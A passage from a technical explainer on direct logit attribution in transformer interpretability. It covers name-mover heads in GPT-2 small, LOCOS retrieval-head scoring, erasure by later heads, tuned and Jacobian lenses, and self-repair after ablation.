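d = gain ⊙ (unembedding[answer] − unembedding[rival])

for each saved output c:
    contribution[c] = d · (c − average of c's entries) / s

constant = bias terms for the answer − bias terms for the rival
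check that the contributions + constant = logit[answer] − logit[rival]
```

With RMSNorm, the analyst skips subtracting the average. To split a head's contribution by position or an MLP layer's by neuron, the analyst replaces c with the smaller terms that add up to it.

The final check catches mistakes that are otherwise hard to notice. If the two sides differ by more than rounding error, the analyst may have left out the positional embedding or a layer's bias vector, or taken s from the wrong position. The model may also apply a nonlinear step after the unembedding, in which case the formula gives the scores before that step.

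## What logit contributions have identified, checked by removing components

Direct logit attribution (DLA) measures how much a component added to a logit in a particular run. It doesn't show that the answer depended on that component, because other components might have added the same amount without it. Researchers therefore remove the components that DLA ranks highest and measure the effect on the output.

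### The missing name in GPT-2 small

In the best-known case, from 2022, Wang and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as the one about Mary and John. Their explanation involves 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they found mainly by patching and sorted into seven groups.

Heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, both counted from 0) raised the logit difference most. At the last token, these "name movers" gave the correct name 59% of their attention on average. The more attention they gave a name, the more strongly they wrote in its direction (correlation above 0.81). The researchers calculated what each of these heads would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five most strongly promoted tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

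Heads 10.7 and 11.10 instead lowered the logit of whichever name they attended to. The researchers speculate that these negative name movers reduce the model's loss when it makes confident mistakes.

These direct contributions don't explain why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". That depends on four heads in layers 7 and 8, called S-inhibition heads (S is the subject, "John"). They attend to the second "John" and change the name movers' queries so that the name movers attend less to "John". Other heads, most of them in still earlier layers, detect that "John" occurs twice. They do this at positions before the one where the model makes its prediction, so their direct contribution to the prediction is exactly zero.

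Removing heads showed that the logit difference depended heavily on the S-inhibition heads. Replacing the outputs of all heads outside the 26 with their averages left a logit difference of about 3.1. Removing the four S-inhibition heads as well reduced it to 0.24, while removing the two negative name movers instead raised it to 4.07. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) later searched GPT-2 small for the smallest set of heads sufficient for the task. Three of the four S-inhibition heads together met its threshold of 0.9, while no single head scored above 0.073 and no pair above 0.466. The smallest sufficient set therefore contains none of the three heads with the largest positive direct contributions.

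Removing the three name movers from the full model reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over. Wang and colleagues selected the eight with the largest direct effects after the removal and called them backup name movers. Four of them behaved much like the originals, and the other four varied. The negative heads also changed, and one of them, 10.7, began to support the correct name. *ObserverBench* (2026) reproduced the backup behaviour by removing whole groups of heads. A later section explains how this compensation works.

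The small drop is consistent with DLA, since the name movers did write "Mary" in the intact model. But it would have been wrong to conclude from their contributions that the model needed them.

The 26 heads alone achieved 87% of the full model's logit difference, but they don't completely explain its behaviour. A search found groups of heads whose removal from both the full model and the 26-head version left the two with logit differences up to 3.09 apart, almost as large as the full model's original logit difference of 3.56.

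If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. The researchers tested this by adding sentences such as "Mary had a good day", and the share of cases in which the model gave the wrong name a higher probability rose from 0.7% to 23%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the share was 0.4%. The prediction relied on knowing about the heads that detect repetition, which DLA alone would not have identified.

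### Heads that retrieve an answer from a long text

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, applied the same idea to much larger models. If a long text says that Yuki lives beside the Eiffel Tower and the question is which character lives in Paris, the model has to find that passage even though the question doesn't mention the Eiffel Tower. A head might read from "Eiffel Tower" but write "Yuki".

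Earlier methods look for retrieval heads by where they attend. One gives a head credit when the token it attends to most is in the relevant passage and is also the token the model produces. This works when the model copies its answer, but not in the Yuki example. In Qwen3-8B and similar models, the alternative is to measure what each head writes. The researchers call their score LOCOS. It uses φⱼ, the contribution of position j through a head from the previous section, but for the answer token alone and without the gain or the normalisation scale. If the passage has n tokens and the whole text has N, then

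score = sum of φⱼ inside the passage − n / (N − n) × sum of φⱼ outside it

The second term is the average contribution of a stretch of the remaining text that is as long as the passage. Subtracting it removes whatever a head adds to the answer regardless of where it attends. In the paper's illustration, a passage of 12 tokens in a text of 3,000 contributes 4.7, and the other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3. Multiplying 58.3 by 12/2,988 gives a second term of 0.23, so the score is about 4.5. The researchers average the scores over the answer tokens of questions that the model answers correctly.

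They ranked the heads of six models with between 8 and 32 billion parameters, then disabled the highest-ranked heads on 800 new questions from NoLiMa, a benchmark of this kind. They call the intervention mean ablation, but it replaces a head's query, the vector that determines where it attends, rather than its output. The head still writes to the residual stream, but the content of the current token no longer guides where it attends. They scored answers with ROUGE-L, which counts the words an answer shares, in the same order, with the correct one. Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 with all its heads intact.

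| Ranking used to choose heads in Qwen3-8B | ROUGE-L without the top 5 | ROUGE-L without the top 50 |
|---|---|---|
| LOCOS | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Attention, measured on copying tasks | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Attention, measured on NoLiMa | 0.428 | 0.337 |

Disabling the top 50 LOCOS heads reduced ROUGE-L almost to zero in five of the six models and to about 0.1 in Qwen3-32B. Disabling random heads left ROUGE-L between 0.358 and 0.402.

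Unlike the earlier rankings, LOCOS measures what heads write and compares the passage with the rest of the text. To separate the effects of these two differences, Gema and colleagues kept the comparison but replaced φⱼ with the attention weight αⱼ. Disabling the top 50 heads in the resulting ranking reduced Qwen3-8B's score to 0.148. The comparison between positions, which doesn't require DLA, therefore accounted for about half of LOCOS's advantage over the best earlier ranking.

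### The circularity objection

The researchers chose these heads because they raise the answer's logit, so disabling them might lower that logit whether or not the heads retrieve anything. If that explained the result, disabling any heads that contribute as much to the answer should do similar damage.

As a control, Gema and colleagues disabled the 50 heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as contributing strongly to the answer, but mainly from outside the passage. ROUGE-L stayed close to its original value, as it did when they disabled random heads. They conclude that the damage from disabling a head depends on where its contribution comes from, not just on its size.

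A score can be negative for two reasons, which weakens this control. A head might raise the answer's logit using text outside the passage, or lower it using the passage itself, as a negative name mover would. The second more easily produces a strongly negative score. In the illustration above, a total of 58.3 from outside the passage counted for only 0.23, whereas a contribution of −2 from inside it would count in full. Disabling heads that oppose the answer should not make the model worse, so the control may partly have tested the wrong heads. A stricter control would choose heads whose total contribution to the answer is as large and positive as that of the top 50, but comes mostly from outside the passage.

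Results on other tasks are stronger evidence against circularity. The researchers disabled the same 50 heads in Qwen3-8B on two benchmarks they had not used for scoring. Accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, where the model combines facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, where it tracks objects through a story. Accuracy stayed near its original level on tasks that don't require retrieval, such as naming the country a city belongs to or adding two numbers, so the heads aren't needed for every kind of answer. Disabling them also harmed literal copying in five of the six models, so their role isn't limited to indirect retrieval.

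### Where attention was the better guide

The attention-only score did about as well as LOCOS on Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B, and better on Gemma-3-27B. Disabling the 20 heads that the attention-only score ranked highest in Gemma-3-27B reduced ROUGE-L to 0.118, while disabling the top 20 from LOCOS reduced it to 0.369.

One possible reason is that later layers transform these heads' output, so projecting it directly gives a poor estimate of its effect. The researchers tested this with the tuned lens, the learned correction mentioned earlier. It closed much of the gap when they disabled many heads, but when they disabled only a few, the heads selected with it caused less damage than those selected by plain LOCOS. The intervention may also favour attention-based rankings, because changing a head's query affects where it attends. Replacing each head's output instead would test whether the ranking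 methods still perform in the same order.

The advantage over earlier methods also varied on the two additional benchmarks, where disabling LOCOS heads did the most damage in six of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. On MuSiQue, disabling heads ranked by their attention on copying tasks did more damage in both Gemma models and in OLMo.

### Groups of heads and single heads

Gema and colleagues compared LOCOS with activation patching of one head at a time, using a corrupted text in which the relevant passage was missing or scrambled. The two methods' top-ten lists shared only two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. That is more overlap than expected by chance, since two random lists of ten from hundreds of heads would usually share none, but the methods clearly differ in which individual heads they rank highest.

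Some disagreement is expected, because patching includes effects that pass through later components and LOCOS does not. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) shows why a researcher might prefer the direct measure. It looks for the heads that resolve the conflict when a prompt's worked examples contradict each other. Patching a head that only detects the conflict removes the conflict, so the head appears to have resolved it. Patching one head at a time can also miss a head whose function is duplicated by others.

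Removing 50 heads together therefore supports a claim about the group. The result would be the same if 10 of the heads produced the whole effect and the other 40 produced none of it. To show that a particular head matters, an analyst has to remove it alone, and also after removing the heads that might replace it.

Even a group of components can have a far smaller effect than DLA suggests. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar, 2026) studied cases where language models write the wrong sign, plus for minus or the reverse, in the middle of a calculation. In five models, DLA attributed the chosen sign mostly to a few late MLP layers. Removing the part of one layer's output that favoured that sign usually had almost no effect. In Llama-3.3-70B, removing it from five layers together lowered the wrong sign's lead over the correct one by 4.25 logits on determinants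 and 7.09 on integrals, more than for any of 40 random sets of five layers. But in Phi-4, replacing the outputs of the 15 highest-contributing layers with their averages lowered the lead by only 1.34 logits, compared with a median lead of 17.8.

One solution is to use DLA only to shortlist components. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave the model Pythia-410M long strings of two symbols and measured how its preference between two answer words shifted with the number of each symbol. They shortlisted the heads whose direct contributions changed most, then built up a set from these heads by testing its members together. Ablating each candidate set had to remove the shift, and patching it in both directions had to reproduce the shift.

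The resulting sets contained 1 to 12 heads, depending on the order of the symbols, and ablating them removed 66% to 92% of the shift. Ablating random heads from the same layers removed 2% to 7%. Eight heads chosen this way also mattered in an ordinary-language task, in which the model judged which of two claims was supported by more reports. Ablating them lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads.

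### Ruling out digits in Sudoku

In a small model trained on one task, researchers can check a logit contribution against the rules of the task. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained a transformer with eight layers and eight heads per layer to solve Sudoku, and it solved 97.5% of new puzzles. Each of its main tokens stands for one digit in one cell, so the model's logits score every possible move.

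Many heads in the middle layers attend mostly to particular rows, columns or 3 × 3 boxes. DLA showed that these heads apply the rules of the game. For example, a head that covers a column lowers the logits for placing a 5 there if the column already contains one, and raises them if it doesn't.

The researchers replaced the outputs of three such heads with averages, then measured the logits of illegal moves. If a head suppresses illegal moves in its own region, replacing its output should raise those logits in that region and nowhere else.

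| Region the head covers | Change in illegal moves' logits in that region | Change in a similar region |
|---|---|---|
| Columns 4–6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| Rows 7–9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| Central box | +0.94 | −0.11 |

All three results match the predicted direction and location. This is a stronger test than showing only that performance falls, because general disruption would probably have affected the comparison region too. The researchers tested only three of the model's 64 heads this way.

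The last MLP layer contains 91 neurons that become active when only one digit is still possible in a particular cell. Each neuron belongs to one cell, and every cell has one or two of them. Projecting a neuron's output vector onto the unembedding gave an average boost of 3.00 to the logits of all nine digits in its cell, and almost nothing to other cells. This boost makes the model fill that cell next but doesn't help it choose the digit. The correct digit already ranked first in 98.8% of cases before this layer. The neuron's measured contribution would therefore be large if the correct move were compared with a move in a different cell, but almost zero if it were compared with another digit in the same cell.

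To test this, the researchers took 1,000 boards on which two cells each had only one possible digit, and ablated the neurons for the cell the model was about to fill. The correct move's logit fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, while the logit for the other cell rose by 0.66. The boost of 3.00 appears to be the effect per unit of activation. The neurons' average activation rises by at least 3 when only one digit remains, so an effect of 9 or more is plausible, which is consistent with the drop of 11.4.

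A neuron's output weights can be misleading if its activations are ignored. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (Konda, 2026) studies a model that sorts elliptic curves, a type of equation from number theory, into two classes. Direct logit attribution showed that the last MLP layer contributed 3.2 times as much on average as the other MLP layer. But the five neurons in that layer with the largest output weights towards either class separated the classes no better than chance. A classifier fitted to 20 other neurons, chosen because their activations differed most between the classes, separated the classes almost perfectly.

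A neuron with a large output weight does little to separate the classes if it is equally active for both. Multiplying each weight by the difference in the neuron's average activation between the classes would rank the neurons more usefully. Konda's fitted classifier shows that the 20 neurons contain enough information to separate the classes, but only removing them together would show how much the model depends on them.

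## Effects that pass through later components, and outputs that are erased

In the task with two names, the S-inhibition heads matter because they change where later heads attend. Direct logit attribution (DLA) leaves such effects out. It also gives a component full credit for what it wrote, even if a later component erased that output.

### The direct and indirect terms

Suppose an attention head writes the vector a at the last position. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, splits the logits into two terms:

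logits = W_U(a + R(a)) = W_U a + W_U R(a)

W_U is the unembedding matrix, and R(a) is the sum of what later components write after reading a stream that contains a. DLA measures only the first term. For simplicity, the formula leaves out the normalisation and what other components had already written to the stream.

The second term is not all due to the head, because later components would have written something without it. To isolate the head's share, the analyst can compare R(a) with R(0), which is what the later components write if the head writes nothing:

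net effect of a = W_U a + W_U [R(a) − R(0)]

For example, a head might add 0.1 to a logit difference directly, while later components add 3.4 if the head writes its output and 0.4 if it doesn't. The head's net effect is 0.1 + (3.4 − 0.4) = 3.1, but DLA attributes only 0.1 to it. The change in the later components' contribution can also be negative, in which case DLA overstates the head's effect.

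### Rescaling, re-mixing and nonlinear processing

In an appendix to their study of retrieval heads, Gema and colleagues list three reasons why a head's direct score can differ from its true contribution.

**Rescaling.** Their score leaves out the final normalisation. The DLA formula given earlier avoids this error without a learned correction, because it uses the recorded scale and the gain.

A later attention head can read the first head's output a, transform it and write the result back. If the later head gives the last position an attention weight α, this adds α × d · (W_OV a) to the logit difference, ignoring normalisation. Suppose the first head contributes 2 directly, α is 0.5 and d · (W_OV a) is −5. The later head then adds −2.5, so the two contributions sum to −0.5 and the direct score has the wrong sign for the combined effect.

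**Nonlinear processing by later MLP layers.** Suppose heads A and B each write 1 to a direction that an MLP neuron reads, and the neuron's activation is max(0, input − 1). The neuron outputs 1 if both heads are active and 0 if only one is. The effect of head A therefore depends on whether head B is active, and no fixed share of the neuron's output can be attributed to either head. If the neuron promotes the answer but the heads' own outputs have no component in the answer's direction, both heads have a direct score of zero.

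Gema and colleagues describe rescaling and re-mixing as linear, so a learned linear correction could in principle account for them. Such a correction can at best capture the average response of the later MLP layers, because their processing is nonlinear.

In the re-mixing example, doubling a doubles the −2.5 only if α stays at 0.5, but a can also change α, as the output of the S-inhibition heads does. Even if a doesn't affect α, a single correction for all prompts can only use the average α. If α is 0.5 for half the prompts and 0 for the rest, the correction uses 0.25 and predicts −1.25 for every prompt, although the actual value is either −2.5 or 0.

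### Why early components suffer most

In GPT-2 small, 132 later heads and 12 MLP layers can read the output of a head in layer 0, but only one MLP layer can read the output of a head in layer 11. The earlier a component writes its output, the more components can transform, amplify or remove it.

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, measured how much of a written vector's direction survives to the end of a model with GPT-2 small's architecture. A vector written before the second layer kept about 10% of its direction, and one written in the last third of the layers kept up to 80%.

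Early components may also write information in a form that the unembedding can't decode. Oskin tested whether scores could detect the connection between a component in the middle of the model and a later component that reads from it. The correlation was −0.02 when the writer was scored through the unembedding and the reader through its own layer's representation, but 0.28 when both were scored in the reader's representation. Scoring the writer through the unembedding therefore missed an existing connection.

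Gema and colleagues found a possible example in Gemma-3-12B. Several heads in layer 0 had some of the highest direct scores but didn't rank highly in activation patching of single heads. Later components may transform or cancel what these heads write. Or the heads may matter, but other heads make up for the loss of any one of them. Disabling only the layer-0 heads, all at once, would help distinguish these explanations. If performance stayed the same, their high scores would probably be misleading.

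### The tuned lens as a partial remedy

The tuned lens, from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* by Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, corrects for some of what later layers do. For the residual stream h after layer l, it computes

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A_l h + b_l)

The matrix A_l converts from layer l's format for representing information to the final layer's. The vector b_l stands in for what later layers add on average. The researchers keep the model fixed and train A_l and b_l to make the lens's predictions match the model's final predictions as closely as possible.

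The correction can be large. In the language models BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top prediction was often the input token in more than half of the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average predictions differed from the model's by about 4 to 5 bits in most layers, where 0 bits means identical. For comparison, the final predictions of a small and a large Pythia model differed by 0.0068 bits. The tuned lens greatly reduced this bias.

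To score a single component, the analyst applies the same matrix to its output c:

corrected score = u(y) · (A_l c)

Gema and colleagues used a score of this kind on Gemma-3-27B. The highest-scoring heads were still mostly in layers 35 to 60, but two heads in layer 11 also stood out. These may be early retrieval heads that the direct score misses, though the correction alone doesn't show that the model depends on them.

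### What the corrected score means

An ordinary DLA contribution is the amount that the component added to the logit in this run. The corrected score instead estimates what the model will eventually predict, given what the component wrote, so the corrected scores no longer add up to the logit. Suppose one head adds 2 to the logit difference and a later head always removes 1.8 of it. If the lens has learned this pattern, it gives the first head a score of 0.2. The later head still has its own score of about −1.8, which counts the removal a second time, so the two scores add up to about −1.6 instead of the correct 0.2.

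The lens also learns from correlations. If an early head detects French text and other heads produce the French words, the lens may still translate the early head's output into French words, because the two tend to occur together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the tuned lens mainly shows what a model is likely to predict, rather than what it is computing at that layer. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues similarly objected that on problems with an unstated intermediate step, the lens tends to show the final answer instead of that step.

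Belrose and colleagues tested whether the lens relies on the same information as the model. In one layer of Pythia-410M, they found the directions that most influenced the lens, removed each one from the model's activations and measured how much the model's output changed. The effects on the lens and on the model were closely correlated (0.89). In a smaller Pythia model, they compared how the lens's output and the model's output changed. The changes were more alike in later layers, so the lens is least faithful in the early layers, where DLA most needs correcting.

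A more recent method, the Jacobian lens, comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026). Instead of fitting a matrix to the model's predictions, it calculates how a small change in a layer's activation would change the final residual stream, then averages the result over 1,000 prompts:

J_l = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_l

This matrix replaces the later layers. It is calculated through the model's own later layers, so it measures a causal effect, but only for small changes and only on average. A head whose effect depends on the prompt can have an average effect near zero but still strongly affect one answer. The average also includes effects on later tokens, so the result isn't specific to the next token. In roughly the first third of the model, the researchers found the lens's output noisy and largely uninterpretable.

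### A head whose output disappears

Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2021 that some components might manage the residual stream's limited space by clearing information that later layers no longer need. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a four-layer language model trained on web text and Python code. They define erasure in three steps: a component writes its output to the stream, other components read that output, and a later component also reads it and writes the negative of that output.

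To measure how much of a component's output b is present in another vector a, they use the projection ratio:

PR(a, b) = (a · b) / ‖b‖²

If a head writes b = (3, 4) and the stream afterwards is (7, 1), the ratio is 25 / 25 = 1, so the head's output is fully present. If a later component then writes (−3, −3), that component's ratio is −21 / 25 = −0.84. The stream becomes (4, −2), and its ratio falls to 4 / 25 = 0.16.

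Janiak and colleagues calculated these ratios for every component on 300 samples of the model's training data. Head 2 in layer 0 (L0H2) stood out because the ratio for its output stayed at about 1 until the end of layer 1, then fell close to 0 after the attention heads in layer 2. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 consistently wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2, and together they removed a median of about 91% of its output across samples and positions.

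These six heads might have been writing in that direction for reasons unrelated to L0H2. To test this, the researchers subtracted L0H2's output from the values that the heads copy, without changing their attention patterns. The share of L0H2's output that remained after the layer 2 heads rose from 0.12 to 0.91, so most of the erasure depends on the heads reading what L0H2 wrote. The share then fell in the following layers instead, which suggests that other components can also erase the output.

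### How erasure appears in logit contributions

The researchers then used DLA to compare L0H2 with the six erasing heads. At every position in 30 text samples, they measured contributions to the logit difference between the model's two most likely next tokens. For the erasing heads, they counted only the part of the output that depended on reading L0H2's output. To isolate this part, they cut the path from L0H2 to the erasing heads and subtracted the resulting output from the heads' normal output.

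The contributions of L0H2 and the erasing heads had a correlation of −0.70. The fitted line had a slope of −0.61, so the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution on average.

This is less than the 91% measured with the projection ratio, possibly because the erasing heads don't write the exact negative of L0H2's output. For example, if L0H2 writes (2, 0) and the erasing heads write (−1.8, −0.6), the projection ratio is −3.6 / 4 = −0.9, so the heads remove 90% of the vector. But if the logit-difference direction is (1, −1), L0H2 contributes 2 to the logit difference and the erasing heads contribute −1.8 + 0.6 = −1.2, which cancels only 60%. So the projection ratio can show that erasure occurs, but it doesn't measure how much of a particular logit contribution survives.

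### Four misleading prompts

Janiak and colleagues next looked for prompts on which DLA would be misleading. They chose four tokens that L0H2's output tends to promote and, for each token, wrote a prompt that made it the model's top prediction.

| Prompt | Top prediction | Second prediction | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" | bottom | top | 1.07 |
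| "I went to university at Michigan" | State | University | 1.89 |
| The start of a method definition in a Python class | two underscores | get | 3.02 |
| "The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist" | Church | church | 0.94 |

On each prompt, DLA gave L0H2 a sizeable contribution in favour of the model's top prediction. This contribution hardly changed when the researchers replaced the head's input with its input from 300 unrelated texts of the same length. This suggests that the head was not responding to the word "top" in the cupboard prompt and promoting its opposite, although the DLA result alone could easily be read that way. The same replacement strongly affected four other heads with large contributions.

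L0H2 therefore wasn't responding to the words in the prompt. The replacement texts had the same number of tokens, so the head could still have been responding to position.

A head that always promotes "bottom" would pass this test even if no later component erased its output, so the test does not establish erasure. The correction described earlier, subtracting a head's average contribution over other texts, would leave L0H2 near zero on all four prompts. The erasure measurements show that later components erase much of even this constant contribution before the model makes its prediction.

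### Correct terms and a wrong reading

Janiak and colleagues conclude that L0H2's DLA results may be largely artefacts of erasure. The arithmetic of DLA is still correct. The table shows a made-up example in which an eraser responds to a writer.

| Component | Contribution in the normal run | Contribution if the writer writes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | 2.0 | 0 |
| Eraser | −1.3 | 0.5 |
| All others | 1.0 | 1.0 |
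| Logit difference | 1.7 | 1.5 |

The contributions in the normal run add up to the model's actual logit difference, 1.7. The writer contributes 2.0 directly, which is its effect if everything else stays fixed. But removing the writer would reduce the logit difference by only 0.2, because the eraser would then have nothing to remove.

The eraser's contribution of −1.3 combines −1.8 from removing the writer's output with 0.5 from the rest of what it writes, which supports the answer. This total is also easy to misread as a sign that the eraser only opposes the answer. Adding the −1.8 to the writer's contribution instead gives the writer's net effect, 2.0 − 1.8 = 0.2.

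An erased output can still be important, even though the net effect in this table is small. By definition, other components read the output before it is erased. If one of them used it to add 3 to the logit difference, removing the writer would lower the contribution of "all others" from 1.0 to −2.0, and the writer's net effect would be 3.2. The direct contribution of 2.0 would then understate the net effect instead of overstating it. A direct contribution therefore sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on a component's net effect.

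### Checking for erasure

Janiak and colleagues recommend testing a component on varied prompts, especially ones with different correct answers. If L0H2 always favours "bottom" over "top" by the same amount, its contribution is positive when the correct answer is "bottom", negative when it is "top", and zero on average over equal numbers of both. Testing many prompts that all have "bottom" as the correct answer would not reveal the problem.

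Varying the prompts exposes a component that writes the same thing every time, but it can miss other cases of erasure. If a head correctly promotes "bottom" or "top" according to the prompt, and a later head removes its output each time, the first head's average direct logit attribution would stay high even though little of its contribution would reach the model's output.

The researchers therefore also recommend activation patching, which lets the later components respond. Patching shows a component's total effect but not why it differs from the direct contribution. The projection ratio, which requires only one run of the model, can help explain the gap by showing where an output disappears. Cutting the path from the earlier component to the later one then tests whether the later one is responding to it.

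Their evidence comes from one head, L0H2, in one small model. They picked it because its results were the most interesting of the components they examined, so the study shows that DLA can fail in this way but not how often.

### Evidence from larger models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 find that later parts of much larger models also counteract the output of earlier parts. These studies mostly examine whole layers, and none of those described here repeats Janiak and colleagues' combination of tests on a single head.

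The most direct evidence comes from *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next layer adds, over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the additions of neighbouring layers tended to point in opposing directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Layers further apart showed no such pattern. The effect was strongest in the first two thirds of each model, and it developed during pretraining.

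To check that a layer was responding to the one before it, the researchers scaled the earlier layer's output before the later layer read it. The later layer opposed the output more strongly when it was doubled and less strongly when it was shrunk, and the relationship was nearly linear. When they removed the output, the later layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing output, partly replacing it.

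If two neighbouring layers write vectors of equal length, a cosine similarity of −0.2 means that the second removes a net 20% of what the first wrote. That is far less than the 91% in GELU-4L, but it is an average, and the amount varies widely between directions. Patrawala and colleagues examined the 50 directions that made up the largest part of a layer's output and calculated how the next layer would respond to a small change in each. The responses clustered around −1, which means complete removal, and 0.5, which means strengthening by half. They suggest that a layer writes several possible interpretations of a token and the next layer removes the wrong ones, though they haven't tested this.

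The contribution that DLA assigns to a component in the middle of Llama 3 may therefore include output that the next layer removes. Adding up the contributions of neighbouring layers would cancel some of it. The late components that DLA often ranks highest should be less affected, because the pattern is weaker in late layers.

GPT-2, the subject of many DLA studies, doesn't show this pattern, but its individual heads could still erase earlier outputs. In GELU-4L, which has a similar architecture, the erasing heads are two layers after L0H2, so comparing neighbouring layers would have missed them. MLP layers can also erase earlier outputs, as the next section explains.

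*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) compares each layer's output with the whole residual stream instead. The similarity is positive at first, but for most of the first half of the network the layers' outputs oppose the stream, which the paper describes as feature erasure. Near the middle, the layers switch to strengthening the stream. This is weaker evidence of erasure in the sense used here, because it doesn't identify which earlier component's output a layer is opposing.

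In an extreme case, the activations of a few tokens contain enormous values. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced these values through Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The paper counts each layer's attention heads as one block and its MLP as another, which gives Qwen2.5-7B 56 blocks. In that model, blocks 8 and 10 write the enormous values, and blocks 54 and 55 write values of similar size with the opposite sign. If a model makes its prediction at one of these tokens, DLA could give both groups of blocks huge contributions that almost cancel. Most predictions are unaffected, because few tokens have such values.

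Large contributions of opposite sign are common at the output. Oskin split the logits of 18 models into contributions from single MLP neurons and single channels of attention heads. The contributions against the predicted token added up to a median of seven times the net contribution in its favour, so a net contribution of 1 would consist of about 8 in favour and 7 against. Some of this cancellation may be erasure, but components can also oppose each other without either responding to the other.

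Much of this activity isn't needed to produce the prediction. In the model with GPT-2 small's architecture, Oskin kept eight neurons or channels at the position of the prediction, set all the others there to zero and let the eight recompute their outputs. The model still predicted the same token. When the eight were chosen at random, the model didn't predict the same token in any of 115 predictions.

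## Why removing a component changes the output by a different amount

Suppose direct logit attribution (DLA) shows that an attention head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token. If nothing else changed, removing the head would lower that logit by 0.5. In practice the logit might fall by only 0.2, because removing the head also changes the outputs of later components and the normalisation scale.

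Removing a component can also change the output when its direct attribution is zero. Agarwal and colleagues found late heads in a Gemma model that contributed nothing directly to the choice between a plus and a minus sign. Ablating these heads still shifted the model's preference on integrals, through their effect on later MLP layers.

### Measuring self-repair

Self-repair means that later parts of a model make up for the loss of an ablated component. Rushing and Nanda measure it as

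self-repair = change in the logit − change in the ablated head's direct effect

In the example above, which comes from the same paper, the head's direct effect falls from 0.5 to about 0, a change of −0.5, while the logit changes by −0.2. Self-repair is therefore −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Measured self-repair is a net figure. Suppose later components normally use the head's output to add another 0.4 to the logit, and a backup head adds 0.7 when the first head is removed. The logit then changes by −0.5 − 0.4 + 0.7 = −0.2, so the measured self-repair is again 0.3, although the backup head restored 0.7. Without the backup head, the logit would fall by 0.9 and the formula would give −0.4. Rushing and Nanda call such a case downstream breakage.

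### The Hydra study

McGrath and colleagues called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when it loses one. They studied Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer language model, on 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they compared its direct effect on the logit of the model's top prediction with the change in that logit when they ablated the layer.

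Ablation was expected to have at least as large an effect on the output as the component's direct effect, since it removes the direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers. Instead, the direct effect was larger for most prompts and layers, and the two measures agreed poorly except in the late layers.

To find out why, they measured every layer's direct effect again after each ablation. In one example, they ablated the attention heads in layer 18. The contribution of the attention heads in layer 20 then grew substantially, while other attention layers barely changed. Many MLP layers that had been lowering the logit now lowered it less, because there was less for them to cancel. Both changes raise the logit, but only the change in layer 20 adds new support for the answer.

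Compensation was most predictable for attention layer 23, where a linear fit to the direct effect explained 92% of the variation. Almost all of that compensation came from MLP layers erasing less, but other attention layers contributed more when an earlier layer was ablated. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so ablating a layer that contributes 1.0 would lower the logit by only about 0.3.

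Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads develop because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But Chinchilla 7B shows self-repair and was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for it. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training may occasionally break components even without dropout, which would favour models that still work when a component fails, but they have not tested this.

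### Single heads on ordinary text

Because removing a whole layer is a drastic change and factual prompts are a narrow test, Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on general text, in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. For each head, they focused on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest, since most heads contribute substantially to only a few predictions.

In every family, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair. The repair was usually partial, so removing a head still lowered the logit on average, but its size varied greatly from token to token. For one head in layer 20 of Pythia-410M, the direct effect on a token had no clear relationship with the change in the logit after ablation. On some tokens, self-repair exceeded the head's direct effect, and the model did better without the head. An average such as the 70% in the Hydra study is therefore a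 poor guide to the effect of removing one head on one prompt.

Some of the repair came from a few MLP neurons. Each MLP layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, yet in over 40% of cases the neuron that contributed most to the repair made up for a tenth of the ablated head's direct effect. Such neurons typically lowered the correct logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. The neurons involved changed with the prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of tokens. Picking the top neurons after measuring the repair also exaggerates their importance, because many other neurons shift slightly in both directions and their effects largely cancel.

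### Repair by normalisation

A logit can recover even if no later component responds. Let r be the final residual stream, u the token's unembedding vector with the gain included, and S the normalisation scale. Leaving out constants, the logit is u · r / S. Ablating a head changes the stream by Δ and the scale from S to S′, so

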